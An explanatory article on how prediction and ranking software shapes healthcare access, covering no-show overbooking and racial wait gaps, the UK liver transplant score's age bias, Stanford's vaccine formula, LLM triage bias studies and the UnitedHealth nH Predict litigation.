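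There is less evidence from actual waiting rooms. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* used the records of 42,795 patients at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and found that income and the number of caregivers were linked to both missed scans and waits of more than an hour.

The data do not show whether overbooking caused any of those waits, and families short of money or help may have been booked at busier times.

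### Closing the gap

Samorani's team tried several remedies, which Shanklin and colleagues compare by how much longer Black patients waited and how much worse the schedule became.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none (baseline) |
| Same no-show chance for every patient | none | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
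| Minimize the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | no significant gap | 1% |

Dropping the individual predictions removes the gap, but it also removes most of the reason for buying the software. Dropping only the sensitive inputs, such as postcode, marital status and employment, leaves a third of the gap because the data still include patients' past no-shows, which also correlate with race. It makes the schedule worse too, because the predictions are less accurate.

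The most successful remedy leaves the predictions alone and changes what the optimizer minimizes. One way to write the new objective is:

C′ = a × n × max(W_B, W_N) + b × I + c × O

W_B and W_N are the average waits of Black and non-Black patients, and "max" is the larger of the two. Shortening the wait of the group that waits less no longer lowers the value being minimized, so the optimizer moves patients between slots until the two averages are close.

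The loss is only 1%, probably because many different schedules are almost equally good. In the invented three-slot clinic, suppose a patient with a 35% no-show chance replaces one of the 40% patients in the shared slot. The chance that both attend rises from 36% to 39%, and the average wait rises from 7.2 minutes to 7.8. With thousands of appointments, an optimizer can find many swaps with similarly small effects.

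The case for the new objective is that it shares the waiting more evenly at almost no cost to the clinic. Shannon Harris, one of Samorani's co-authors, called the result a "win-win-win situation" in the INFORMS release, which is a little too generous. If Black patients wait less and the total cost hardly changes, some other patients or the doctor probably wait longer.

The method also protects only the groups that someone has specified. Black and non-Black patients can have equal average waits while poor patients of every race wait a long time. In an interview for Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Harris suggested that clinics also check waits by sex and other characteristics, and balance any that are unequal. Another option is to improve the worst slots. Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues (2026), in *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed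 Tomography Scheduling*, describe an earlier model that limits how far average waits can differ between appointment times, so it matters less who gets which slot.

Some clinics may hesitate to use race in scheduling at all. Samorani told Healthcare Brew that the law lets them use any characteristic to predict no-shows. It is less clear whether the law also permits the unequal waits that can result. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) reports that Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski, of Case Western Reserve University, argue that unintentional discrimination by health care AI may violate federal civil rights law. However, a federal rule on discriminatory decision tools leaves out scheduling.

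### The no-show model in Epic's record system

Clinics rarely build these models themselves, because electronic health record systems often include one. In January 2020, Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina of the University of California, San Francisco, published a case study of the model in Epic's system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, the software showed staff a percentage for each appointment. It based this on the patient's personal details, clinical history and past use of care, and on features of the appointment such as the time and day. The personal details included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index.

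These inputs may well improve the predictions. In *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence*, a study of family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania, patients on Medicaid had 64% higher odds of missing a visit than those with commercial insurance, after adjustment for other factors. Uninsured patients had 32% higher odds. But a clinic that overbooks on this basis gives people worse appointments because they are poor. Using body mass index raises a similar problem. The San Francisco team pointed out that a patient with obesity who has trouble getting around might still arrive on time and find the slot overbooked.

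The team rebuilt the model without the personal details but concluded that this would not be enough, since a patient may have missed past visits because an employer refused time off. So they also allowed staff to use the score only in ways that help the patient. Twelve clinics adopted the revised version, and their no-show rates fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. Other changes over that year may explain part of the drop.

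Later accounts have made the harm in this case sound better documented than it was. The Regulatory Review wrote that Epic's tool "apparently encouraged" providers to double-book low-income patients, but according to Becker's Hospital Review, the San Francisco team found the problem before using the model. The case study is good evidence that a widely sold product had inputs that could do harm, but it includes no count of patients harmed. Its main recommendation, according to Health Affairs' *US Response To Coronavirus; Discrimination By Artificial Intelligence; Hot Articles From January* (2020), was that vendors involve ethicists, informatics specialists and operational experts early.

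Developers still propose double-booking. In *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, Hathaway, Yanamala and colleagues (2025) built a model for children's clinics in West Virginia, on which they have a provisional patent. Given one missed and one attended visit, the model gave the missed visit a higher no-show score 90% of the time, compared with 64% when using only the patient's past no-show rate. Medicaid coverage and the parents' employment were among the strongest predictors. For clinics with 20-minute slots, the team proposed at most two double-bookings per four-hour session, placed near the middle. This cap at least limits how many families have to wait.

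Similar accuracy across racial groups is a weak safeguard against unequal waits, because the 30% racial gap in waiting in Samorani's data arose from broadly accurate predictions. Hathaway and colleagues mention this gap and present their own model's similar accuracy across groups as a safeguard.

### Using the score to help patients attend

A clinic can use the same score to decide whom to call. The studies described earlier disagree on how well this works, but if calls cut the risk of a missed visit by 39%, as in the three trials, a 40% no-show chance would fall to about 24%. A clinic that called such patients and single-booked them would leave 24% of slots empty, compared with 16% if it double-booked them without calling. Calling would achieve about two-thirds of double-booking's reduction in empty slots without making anyone wait. But the doctor would see 0.76 patients per slot instead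 of 1.2, so people on the waiting list would be worse off. That is the best argument for overbooking, and *Preventing Patient Absenteeism* (2015) makes it for an endoscopy clinic, projecting that predictive overbooking could significantly increase the use of expensive facilities.

Reminders that patients can answer avoid part of this trade-off. When a patient replies that she cannot come, the clinic can give her slot to someone else without having to guess. In Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi's model, which uses the same kind of weighted cost, personalized reminders could lower the total by 23%. This is a calculation for sessions of up to 14 patients, and real patients may be less willing to reply.

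MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran one of the more informative trials. Its researchers used Epic's software to build a model that predicted no-shows without using race or ethnicity. They selected adult internal medicine patients with at least a 15% predicted chance of missing their visit. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned a random selection of these patients and offered transport or a telehealth visit to anyone who mentioned an obstacle. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the no-show rate among Black patients was 36% lower in the group that got calls. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year, but the result should be treated with some caution because it covers only one subgroup.

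Phone calls can reduce missed appointments without a predictive score. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* compared the years before and after an adolescent and young adult practice began making personal calls in 2017. The share of missed appointments fell from 23.3% to 20.8% overall and from 31.4% to 27.8% among Black patients, with no significant change among White patients. The relative drop for Black patients was about 11%, much smaller than MetroHealth's 36%. The offers of transport may explain some of the gap, but so may differences between the patients or the weaker before-and-after study design. A score is mainly useful to a clinic that cannot call everyone.

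Automated messages are cheaper, and the score can also guide how many to send each patient. In *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders*, a randomized trial at Kaiser Permanente Colorado, two reminders prevented more missed primary care visits than one, particularly among high-risk patients. But *Nudging New York* analysed 53,149 visits to a network of community health centres in New York City and found that a reminder had very little effect on no-shows overall.

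Several organizations now use or sell no-show scores for outreach. Kaiser Permanente Washington (2022) began developing its model with its scheduling department in 2018 and has extended the work to more than a dozen services, including cardiology and oncology. Azara Healthcare, a vendor, leaves race, ethnicity and postcode out of its model but includes known problems with transport and child care, so that staff can see what kind of help to offer. It tells customers that the goal is to prioritize outreach and not to overbook "blindly", which leaves some room for overbooking.

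Vendors' success stories need careful reading. Healthcare IT News' *This FQHC slashed its patient no-show rate with AI in 3 months* credits AI with a quick improvement at a community health centre, but the centre changed its outreach messages at the same time. The article also cites an accuracy of 85% to 90%. If that is the share of all predictions that are correct, it is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that every patient will attend would be correct 77% of the time at an average clinic.

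Some of the strongest predictors of a missed visit are under the clinic's control. In the New York data, the best predictor was whether the patient was assigned to a clinician with a regular list of patients, followed by the time between booking and visit. That delay was the strongest predictor in a study of 1.1 million appointments at 15 Pennsylvania clinics (HealthDay, *Model Developed for Predicting Missed Appointments in Primary Care*, 2025). Patients were especially likely to miss visits booked more than 60 days ahead, and the researchers suggested giving high-risk patients earlier appointments (Medical Economics, 2025).

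In West Virginia, new patients who had waited more than three months for a specialist were less likely to come, so Hathaway's team planned to book a follow-up patient into the same slot. A family that had already waited three months could then arrive on time and have to wait again. Samorani warns in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* that such experiences may lead to more missed visits.

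## Ordering queues and sharing out scarce treatment

A hospital might use queueing software to rank patients on its hip replacement list by pain, mobility and time waited. Referral software marks family doctors' letters as urgent or routine. Other programs sort patients' messages to a clinic, so that a nurse reads about chest pain before a request for a sick note. On an emergency line, a call handler types in the answers to scripted questions, and the software assigns a category that affects how soon an ambulance sets off. Some of these programs use machine learning, and others apply rules that a committee wrote. European Union law classifies AI for emergency triage (sorting patients by urgency) as high-risk.

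### What a wrong place in the queue costs

A hypothetical walk-in clinic has one doctor, who is busy 90% of the time. Patients arrive at random, and each visit takes exactly 20 minutes. Software puts each patient in either a priority class, which takes up 30% of the doctor's time, or a standard class, which takes up 60%. The doctor always calls priority patients first but never interrupts a visit.

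The waits depend on the mean residual service time, W₀, which is the average time a new arrival waits for the doctor to finish with the patient already in the room. The doctor is with a patient 90% of the time, and a visit in progress has 10 minutes left on average, so W₀ is 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes.

A priority patient waits for that visit to end and then for any priority patients ahead of her. Priority patients bring the doctor 0.3 minutes of work for every minute that passes, so if their average wait is W₁, those in line at any moment represent 0.3 × W₁ minutes of work:

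W₁ = W₀ + 0.3W₁, which gives W₁ = W₀ / 0.7, or about 1.4 W₀

A standard patient also waits for the standard patients ahead of her, and for every priority patient who arrives during her wait and goes first:

W₂ = W₀ + 0.3W₁ + 0.6W₂ + 0.3W₂

The first two terms add up to W₁, so W₂ is 10 × W₁, or about 14.3 W₀. If the doctor saw everyone in order of arrival, the average wait would be W₀ / 0.1, or 10 W₀.

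| How the clinic orders patients | Average priority wait | Average standard wait |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 10 W₀ (90 minutes) | 10 W₀ (90 minutes) |
| Two classes | 1.4 W₀ (13 minutes) | 14.3 W₀ (129 minutes) |
| Two classes, with twice as many patients marked priority | 2.5 W₀ (23 minutes) | 25 W₀ (225 minutes) |

Sorting patients by urgency doesn't change the clinic's average wait of 90 minutes. It shortens the wait for urgent patients and lengthens it for standard ones, which is worth doing if the software identifies urgent patients correctly. If it puts an urgent patient in the standard class by mistake, she waits ten times as long as she should, and 39 minutes longer than she would without the software.

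The size of the error in a patient's score is a poor guide to how much longer she will wait. Suppose patients who score at least 60 out of 100 get priority. A man who should score 95 but scores 65 still gets priority. A woman who should score 61 but scores 59 misses the cutoff and waits almost two hours longer. Yet a developer who measured the model's average error would count his error as fifteen times worse than hers.

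The penalty also grows with the workload. If the doctor were busy half the time, a standard patient would wait twice as long as a priority patient. If the doctor were busy 95% of the time, the standard patient would wait twenty times as long. The same software, with the same error rate, can therefore do far more harm in an overstretched service. Staff might mark more patients as urgent to be safe, but both classes wait longer when the priority class doubles in size, as the last row of the table shows.

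When there is only one organ to give, the patient ranked second may get nothing. Under such strict limits, a ranking can shut out a whole group without any error in its scores, as Bachmat and Livni Navon show in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026). In an invented example, a hospital has 100 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have the disease. Group A has full medical records, so the model can give 100 of its members a 55% chance of disease and the rest 5%. Group B's records are incomplete, so the model can only give 200 members a 30% chance and the rest 5%. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, but all 100 appointments go to group A because 100 of its members have the highest scores.

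Those appointments reach 55 people with the disease. Splitting them equally between the groups would reach only about 43, so the hospital has to decide how many missed cases it will accept for a fairer split. It could reduce this trade-off by improving group B's records.

### A score for donated livers

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver transplantation report* for 2024/25 recorded 781 patients on the UK liver transplant list. Before 2018, the service offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need. A fairly simple formula based on a few blood markers measured how severe each patient's disease was.

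In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant began ranking patients nationally for livers from donors who had died of a brain injury. Doctors at the nearest centre still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped. The two kinds of donor are about equally common, but the service's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) shows that donors who died of a brain injury supplied 4,924 of the 6,623 transplants since the change, about three-quarters.

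For each of these livers, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for adults on the list who have chronic liver disease or liver cancer. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor:

Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. If the patient's doctors decline, the liver goes to the next in line.

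The score is a statistical formula. Its developers fitted regression models to the records of past patients, and the weights stay the same until somebody re-estimates them. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, still call it AI, because the weights come from data and the formula is too complex for a doctor to work out mentally.

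The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals for a scheme that allocates donor livers: to put first the sickest patients (need), those who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or those who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). The UK chose benefit. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant expected this to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

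Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. The longer record is more mixed. Before the change, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant has reported figures of 6% to 12%, and no significant change in survival one year after a transplant. Covid-19 disrupted some of those years. It is also hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the score, because offers switched from regional to national at the same time.

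### Why younger patients scored low

In April 2025, seven patient groups called for a review of how the score treats age. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), quoted research that modelled the score using the records of patients assessed in Edinburgh. Older and younger patients had equally severe liver disease by the usual blood-based measure, but very different scores.

| Median for each age group | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
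|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, up to five years | 861 days | 263 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The first row is nearly the same for both groups because most transplant patients of any age survive at least five years, and the formula doesn't count anything after that. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the second row. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the scheme mostly ranks people by need, although it was meant to rank them by benefit.

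Suppose a woman of 30 would live two years without a liver transplant and 40 with one, while a man of 65 would live eight months without one and 12 years with one. The transplant would give her 38 more years and him about 11. But within the five-year window she gains three years and he gains more than four, so he gets the liver.

The developers used five years because they did not have data from longer follow-up. Five-year survival is therefore a proxy label, much like the spending that stood in for illness in the care management score. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had pointed out that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

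Predicting survival over a longer window, such as 30 years, would mean relying on data from patients who had their transplants decades ago, when treatment was different. A longer window would also move older patients down the list, and some of them would die waiting.

The effect on waiting times was large. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. Under the new scheme, that gap grew to 156 days. The gap roughly quadrupled, but the BBC News headline *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* overstates the effect, because younger patients did not wait four times as long as older ones.

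Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh modelling suggests that his claim is slightly too strong. Many younger patients needed a severity score above 60 to have a good chance of an offer, while some older patients could have a good chance with a score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list.

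Olive McGowan, the transplant service's chief nurse, responded to the criticism by telling BBC News that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and give livers to the patients with the greatest need. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, added that any change in favour of one group will disadvantage another. Both points are reasonable, and the trade-off Menon describes is unavoidable when there are too few livers. But McGowan's argument supports ranking patients by need, while the service had presented the scheme as a way to rank them by benefit.

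Patients had trouble finding this out. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed, that her doctors could not override it, and that she could not appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She found out how much her age counted by entering her details into an online calculator that a surgeon's research team had built.

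### Other errors in the liver score, and the planned replacement

The score's second fault was that it predicted people with liver cancer would live longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. As a result, it rarely gave them a liver in the scheme's first three years, not counting a suspension during the pandemic. The developers had fitted a separate model for each group, using different data sources, so neither set of weights looked wrong. The error showed up only when researchers ran the same simulated patients through both models.

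The transplant service re-estimated the weights in October 2022. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it also set the weight for already being in hospital to zero. Other errors were unrelated to statistics. In September 2019, while updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, the service accidentally introduced an untested change that affected how many patients appeared in the liver ranking. The service took eight days to remove it.

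A full review followed in 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, describes the draft recommendations in its response, *NLOS*. The score would be simpler and based on need, with quality of life as one of the measures, and age would not count as an unadjusted variable. Patients would have a right of appeal and a tool for calculating their own scores. The charity noted with concern that the service had not carried out some changes agreed more than five years earlier.

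Giving age less weight would probably make the predictions less accurate, since older patients do die sooner without a transplant. As with the cost models that leave out some inputs, a less accurate score might still share out places in a way that more people accept as fair. But more older patients could die, so the service would need to estimate how many before making the change.

According to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the review was complete by the end of 2025 and implementation was about to begin. Ian Rowe, who co-authored the Edinburgh modelling, is one of the two people leading the implementation. The bulletin gives no date for a new score.

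A rule that uses no prediction can also leave younger patients waiting, as the UK's heart transplant list shows. When an adult's heart became available, the old rule placed children behind adults, and urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. On 2 December 2026 the transplant service announced a new rule, also without prediction, that would put urgently ill children ahead of adults for suitable hearts from the following week. It expects the number of child heart transplants to rise by a third, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026).

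### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California had 5,000 doses for its first round of Covid-19 vaccinations, and many more staff than that wanted one. It ranked staff with what STAT News' *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (2020) calls a "rules-based formula". People had chosen the formula's factors and points, so it was not machine learning.

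Stanford's vaccine formula was meant to favour the staff at highest risk, according to a chief resident's email quoted by Michigan Public (2020). Residents, who are qualified doctors still in training, were treating Covid patients and putting them on ventilators. Yet only seven residents were on the list for the first 5,000 doses, according to ProPublica's report in Route Fifty, *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

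Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) gives two reasons why most residents were left out, both from an email to residents. The formula awarded points for where people worked, and residents got none because they had no assigned location. They also got fewer points for age because they were young.

Suppose a similar formula gives six points for working on a Covid ward, one for working in an office and one for each decade of age. A 30-year-old resident on the Covid ward should get nine points, and a 60-year-old senior doctor who works in an office should get seven. If the resident has no location on file, she gets only three and ranks below him. The points for age are defensible, because Covid is more dangerous for older people, but it is a mistake to treat a missing location as if it meant she had no exposure.

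The senior doctor in this example had real counterparts, according to Stanford's chief residents. In a letter quoted by KQED, they wrote that the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March with no patients to see in person. About 100 residents and fellows protested on 18 December, and a Stanford director told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work."

That explanation leaves out the people who approved the list. Counting the selected staff by job title would have revealed the problem before anyone got a dose. Residents said they had also contacted the vaccine task force, which did not change the list. One of them said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* that residents, senior doctors and department chairs had been left out of the decisions.

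Stanford apologized, dropped the formula and gave more doses to residents and fellows. It probably acted so quickly because the people who lost out worked in the same buildings and could share what they knew. Patients on a liver list cannot see who is above them, and the age gap there took years to become widely known.

### Language models that sort patients

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can sort patients by reading notes or messages in ordinary language. A hospital doesn't have to write a table of points for it, so staff have no table to check for mistakes like Stanford's. Researchers instead test such models by changing one detail about a patient and seeing whether the answer changes.

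The largest test of this kind is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, which Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same medical facts but a different description of the patient's social background. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai.

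According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the social descriptions changed the advice of all nine models. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients.

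Some of these differences would not move the patient back in the queue. A person whom a model wrongly marks as urgent would be seen sooner, and everyone behind them would wait longer. But an unnecessary procedure can injure a patient, and an unwanted psychiatric assessment may make someone less willing to return for care.

The study was an experiment on written cases, so it shows what the models recommended, not what happened to any patient. In a working emergency department, a nurse might overrule a strange recommendation or be too busy to question it. Real notes also describe a patient's background less neatly than a label does. Measuring how often language models delay real patients because of their background would require records of the models' advice, the staff's decisions and the resulting waits.

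Smaller studies suggest that the bias depends on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower. A hospital therefore cannot assume that one model's results apply to another.

Language models may still sort patients better than older software in some respects. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with conventional machine learning on emergency triage and found that they coped better with missing data and with patients who differed from those in the training data. That could be an advantage in an emergency department, where patients often arrive without complete records and a system that treats a blank as a zero can repeat Stanford's mistake. The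 study also examined bias across combinations of sex and race, and its title describes that bias as pervasive.

Telling a model to ignore a patient's social background may not remove socioeconomic bias from its clinical recommendations. Bhansali (2025) tested whether simple changes to the instructions could reduce this bias. The results varied between models and some disparities remained, so a hospital that relies on such an instruction would still have to check whether it works on its own model.

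## Insurance approvals and allotted hours of care

A patient at the front of the queue may still have to wait for an insurer to agree to pay. The health policy research group KFF explains in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that US insurers check whether care is medically necessary before the patient receives it (prior authorization), during the care (concurrent review), and afterward (retrospective review). Together, these checks are usually called utilization review.

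Much of the evidence comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide Medicare benefits. Plans receive a fixed payment per member, so they make more money when a member uses less care. These plans made nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, required fewer than 400,000 in 2023.

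### From a request to a signature

Suppose a hospital wants to send an 82-year-old woman with a repaired hip to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists help people recover after a hospital stay. Her insurer is UnitedHealthcare, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage companies.

The table combines two sources on how that company handles requests. One is UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The other is the report *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), in which the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations draws on internal company documents. The company may not have used every tool for every service.

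| Step | What software can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital requests a stay | Draft the request from her chart | Hospital staff |
| The insurer sorts the request | Approve it, or set it aside for review | Nobody, if the software approves it |
| A nurse or therapist reviews it | Point to relevant passages in her records | The reviewer, who can approve but not deny |
| A doctor reviews it, if the first reviewer has not approved it | Point to relevant passages in her records | The doctor, who can approve or deny |
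| She is in the facility | Forecast her length of stay and help set the next review date | A coordinator, who can extend coverage, or a doctor, who can end it |

In 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee tentatively approved a model for the second step. Among other things, it weighed how often the company already denied a service, how prone the service was to fraud or waste, and how much the company would save by approving it without using staff time. The committee also approved a tool for the reviewers that cut six to ten minutes from each review in internal tests.

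UnitedHealth says a doctor signs every denial, but software affects which requests reach the doctor, what evidence the doctor sees first, and when anyone reassesses the patient.

### How a forecast of days becomes a limit

The best-known forecasting tool is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays and has been part of UnitedHealth since 2020. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. Its reports estimate how long the patient will stay, how much therapy she will get, how well she will recover and what help she will need at home.

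The Senate report describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care, based on similar patients. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

A forecast of how long patients will need care can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 29 days, an average of 16.6. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, six have already gone home, but the other four lose a total of 25 days of care. The average paid stay falls to 14.1 days, and if those shortened stays enter the database, the next forecast will be shorter.

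The forecast would do much less harm if it were used only to decide when to check on the patient. UnitedHealth says it uses nH Predict this way. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, consult the forecast when they set review dates, but they use their own clinical judgment to decide the schedule. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor. In the example, the last four patients would get the days they need if they had a careful review on day 17.

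Performance targets can make the review date a limit again. Potter, citing STAT's reporting on internal naviHealth documents, writes that the company's 2023 target was to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 16.6-day forecast, 1% is about four hours. The target presumably applied to an average over many patients, but a coordinator who allowed one patient twelve extra days would still have to make up most of them by shortening other stays.

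The 2019 case fits this pattern, but it also fits an honest review that happened to fall on day 17 and found the patient ready to leave. Telling the two apart would require records of the forecast, the review date and the patient's condition in many cases.

### The suit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a federal suit in Minnesota alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The plaintiffs want to represent all Medicare Advantage members who lost benefits in this way since November 2019.

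UnitedHealth denies this. In its February 2026 filing, the company says that only doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it for some part before then.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims concern whether UnitedHealthcare kept the promise it made to members in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The case could end without any ruling on whether Lokken or anyone else needed more care.

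The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid its coordinators, and of what its internal AI review board did. It does not have to produce the source code, data or rules. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

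The latest dispute is over whether members overpaid for their plans. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that they did, because they paid for a review by clinicians and did not get one. UnitedHealth sought to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The court allowed this on 1 September 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026) denied all liability.

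A trial is at least a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set December 2027 as the trial-ready date. Those dates may now be later, because at the September hearing Elkins extended an earlier deadline by a month and told both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines.

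### What the Senate investigators found

The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. It asked for denial rates for post-acute care, which is care in nursing facilities, rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals after a hospital stay. Insurers did not have to publish these rates separately.

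| UnitedHealthcare prior authorization requests denied at first | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The first row alone does not show the ninefold rise for skilled nursing facilities. That rise came as UnitedHealthcare moved management of post-acute care to naviHealth, whose first full year in charge of requests for that care was 2022. The investigators found no sign that members' need for such care had fallen.

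The rates measure refusals to admit patients to a facility, while the suit is mainly about cutting short the stays of patients already there. The rates are therefore weaker evidence about nH Predict than some accounts suggest. The March 2026 court order, for example, links them to the company's adoption of the tool.

A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth connects the nH Predict algorithm to admissions. According to the presentation's notes, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided who was admitted.

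CVS's documents reveal more about incentives. The company calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying Medicare Advantage members' requests for inpatient care. It later tested a model built to "maximize approvals" and found that it approved too many cases the company thought it should deny. CVS called these approvals mistakes, and they were ten times as common for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions. Because CVS defined mistakes by its own view of what to deny, a low mistake rate would not necessarily mean that a model assessed medical need accurately.

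In 2022 CVS gave low priority to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations because the plan would have reduced its savings too much. Its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it reviewed grew by 57.5%, while its membership grew by roughly 40%.

Humana's record suggests that an insurer can deny more care without new software. Its denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it held training sessions that stressed the cost of these stays to its reviewers. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests. It called the three companies' figures troubling regardless of whether software or human discretion produced them.

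### What appeals show about wrong denials

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published newer figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 companies, which cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives the main results, which appear below with Potter's figures for all services and the allegations about nH Predict.

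| | Share of requests denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appealed denials reversed | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | about 6% (3.2 million of nearly 50 million) | about 12% | more than 80% | about 10% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, 19 companies, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | about 17% |
| nH Predict, as alleged in the suit | not given | about 0.2% | about 90% | about 0.2% |

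The last column is the product of the two before it. The product in the third row depends on reading the alleged 0.2% as a share of the patients who received a denial.

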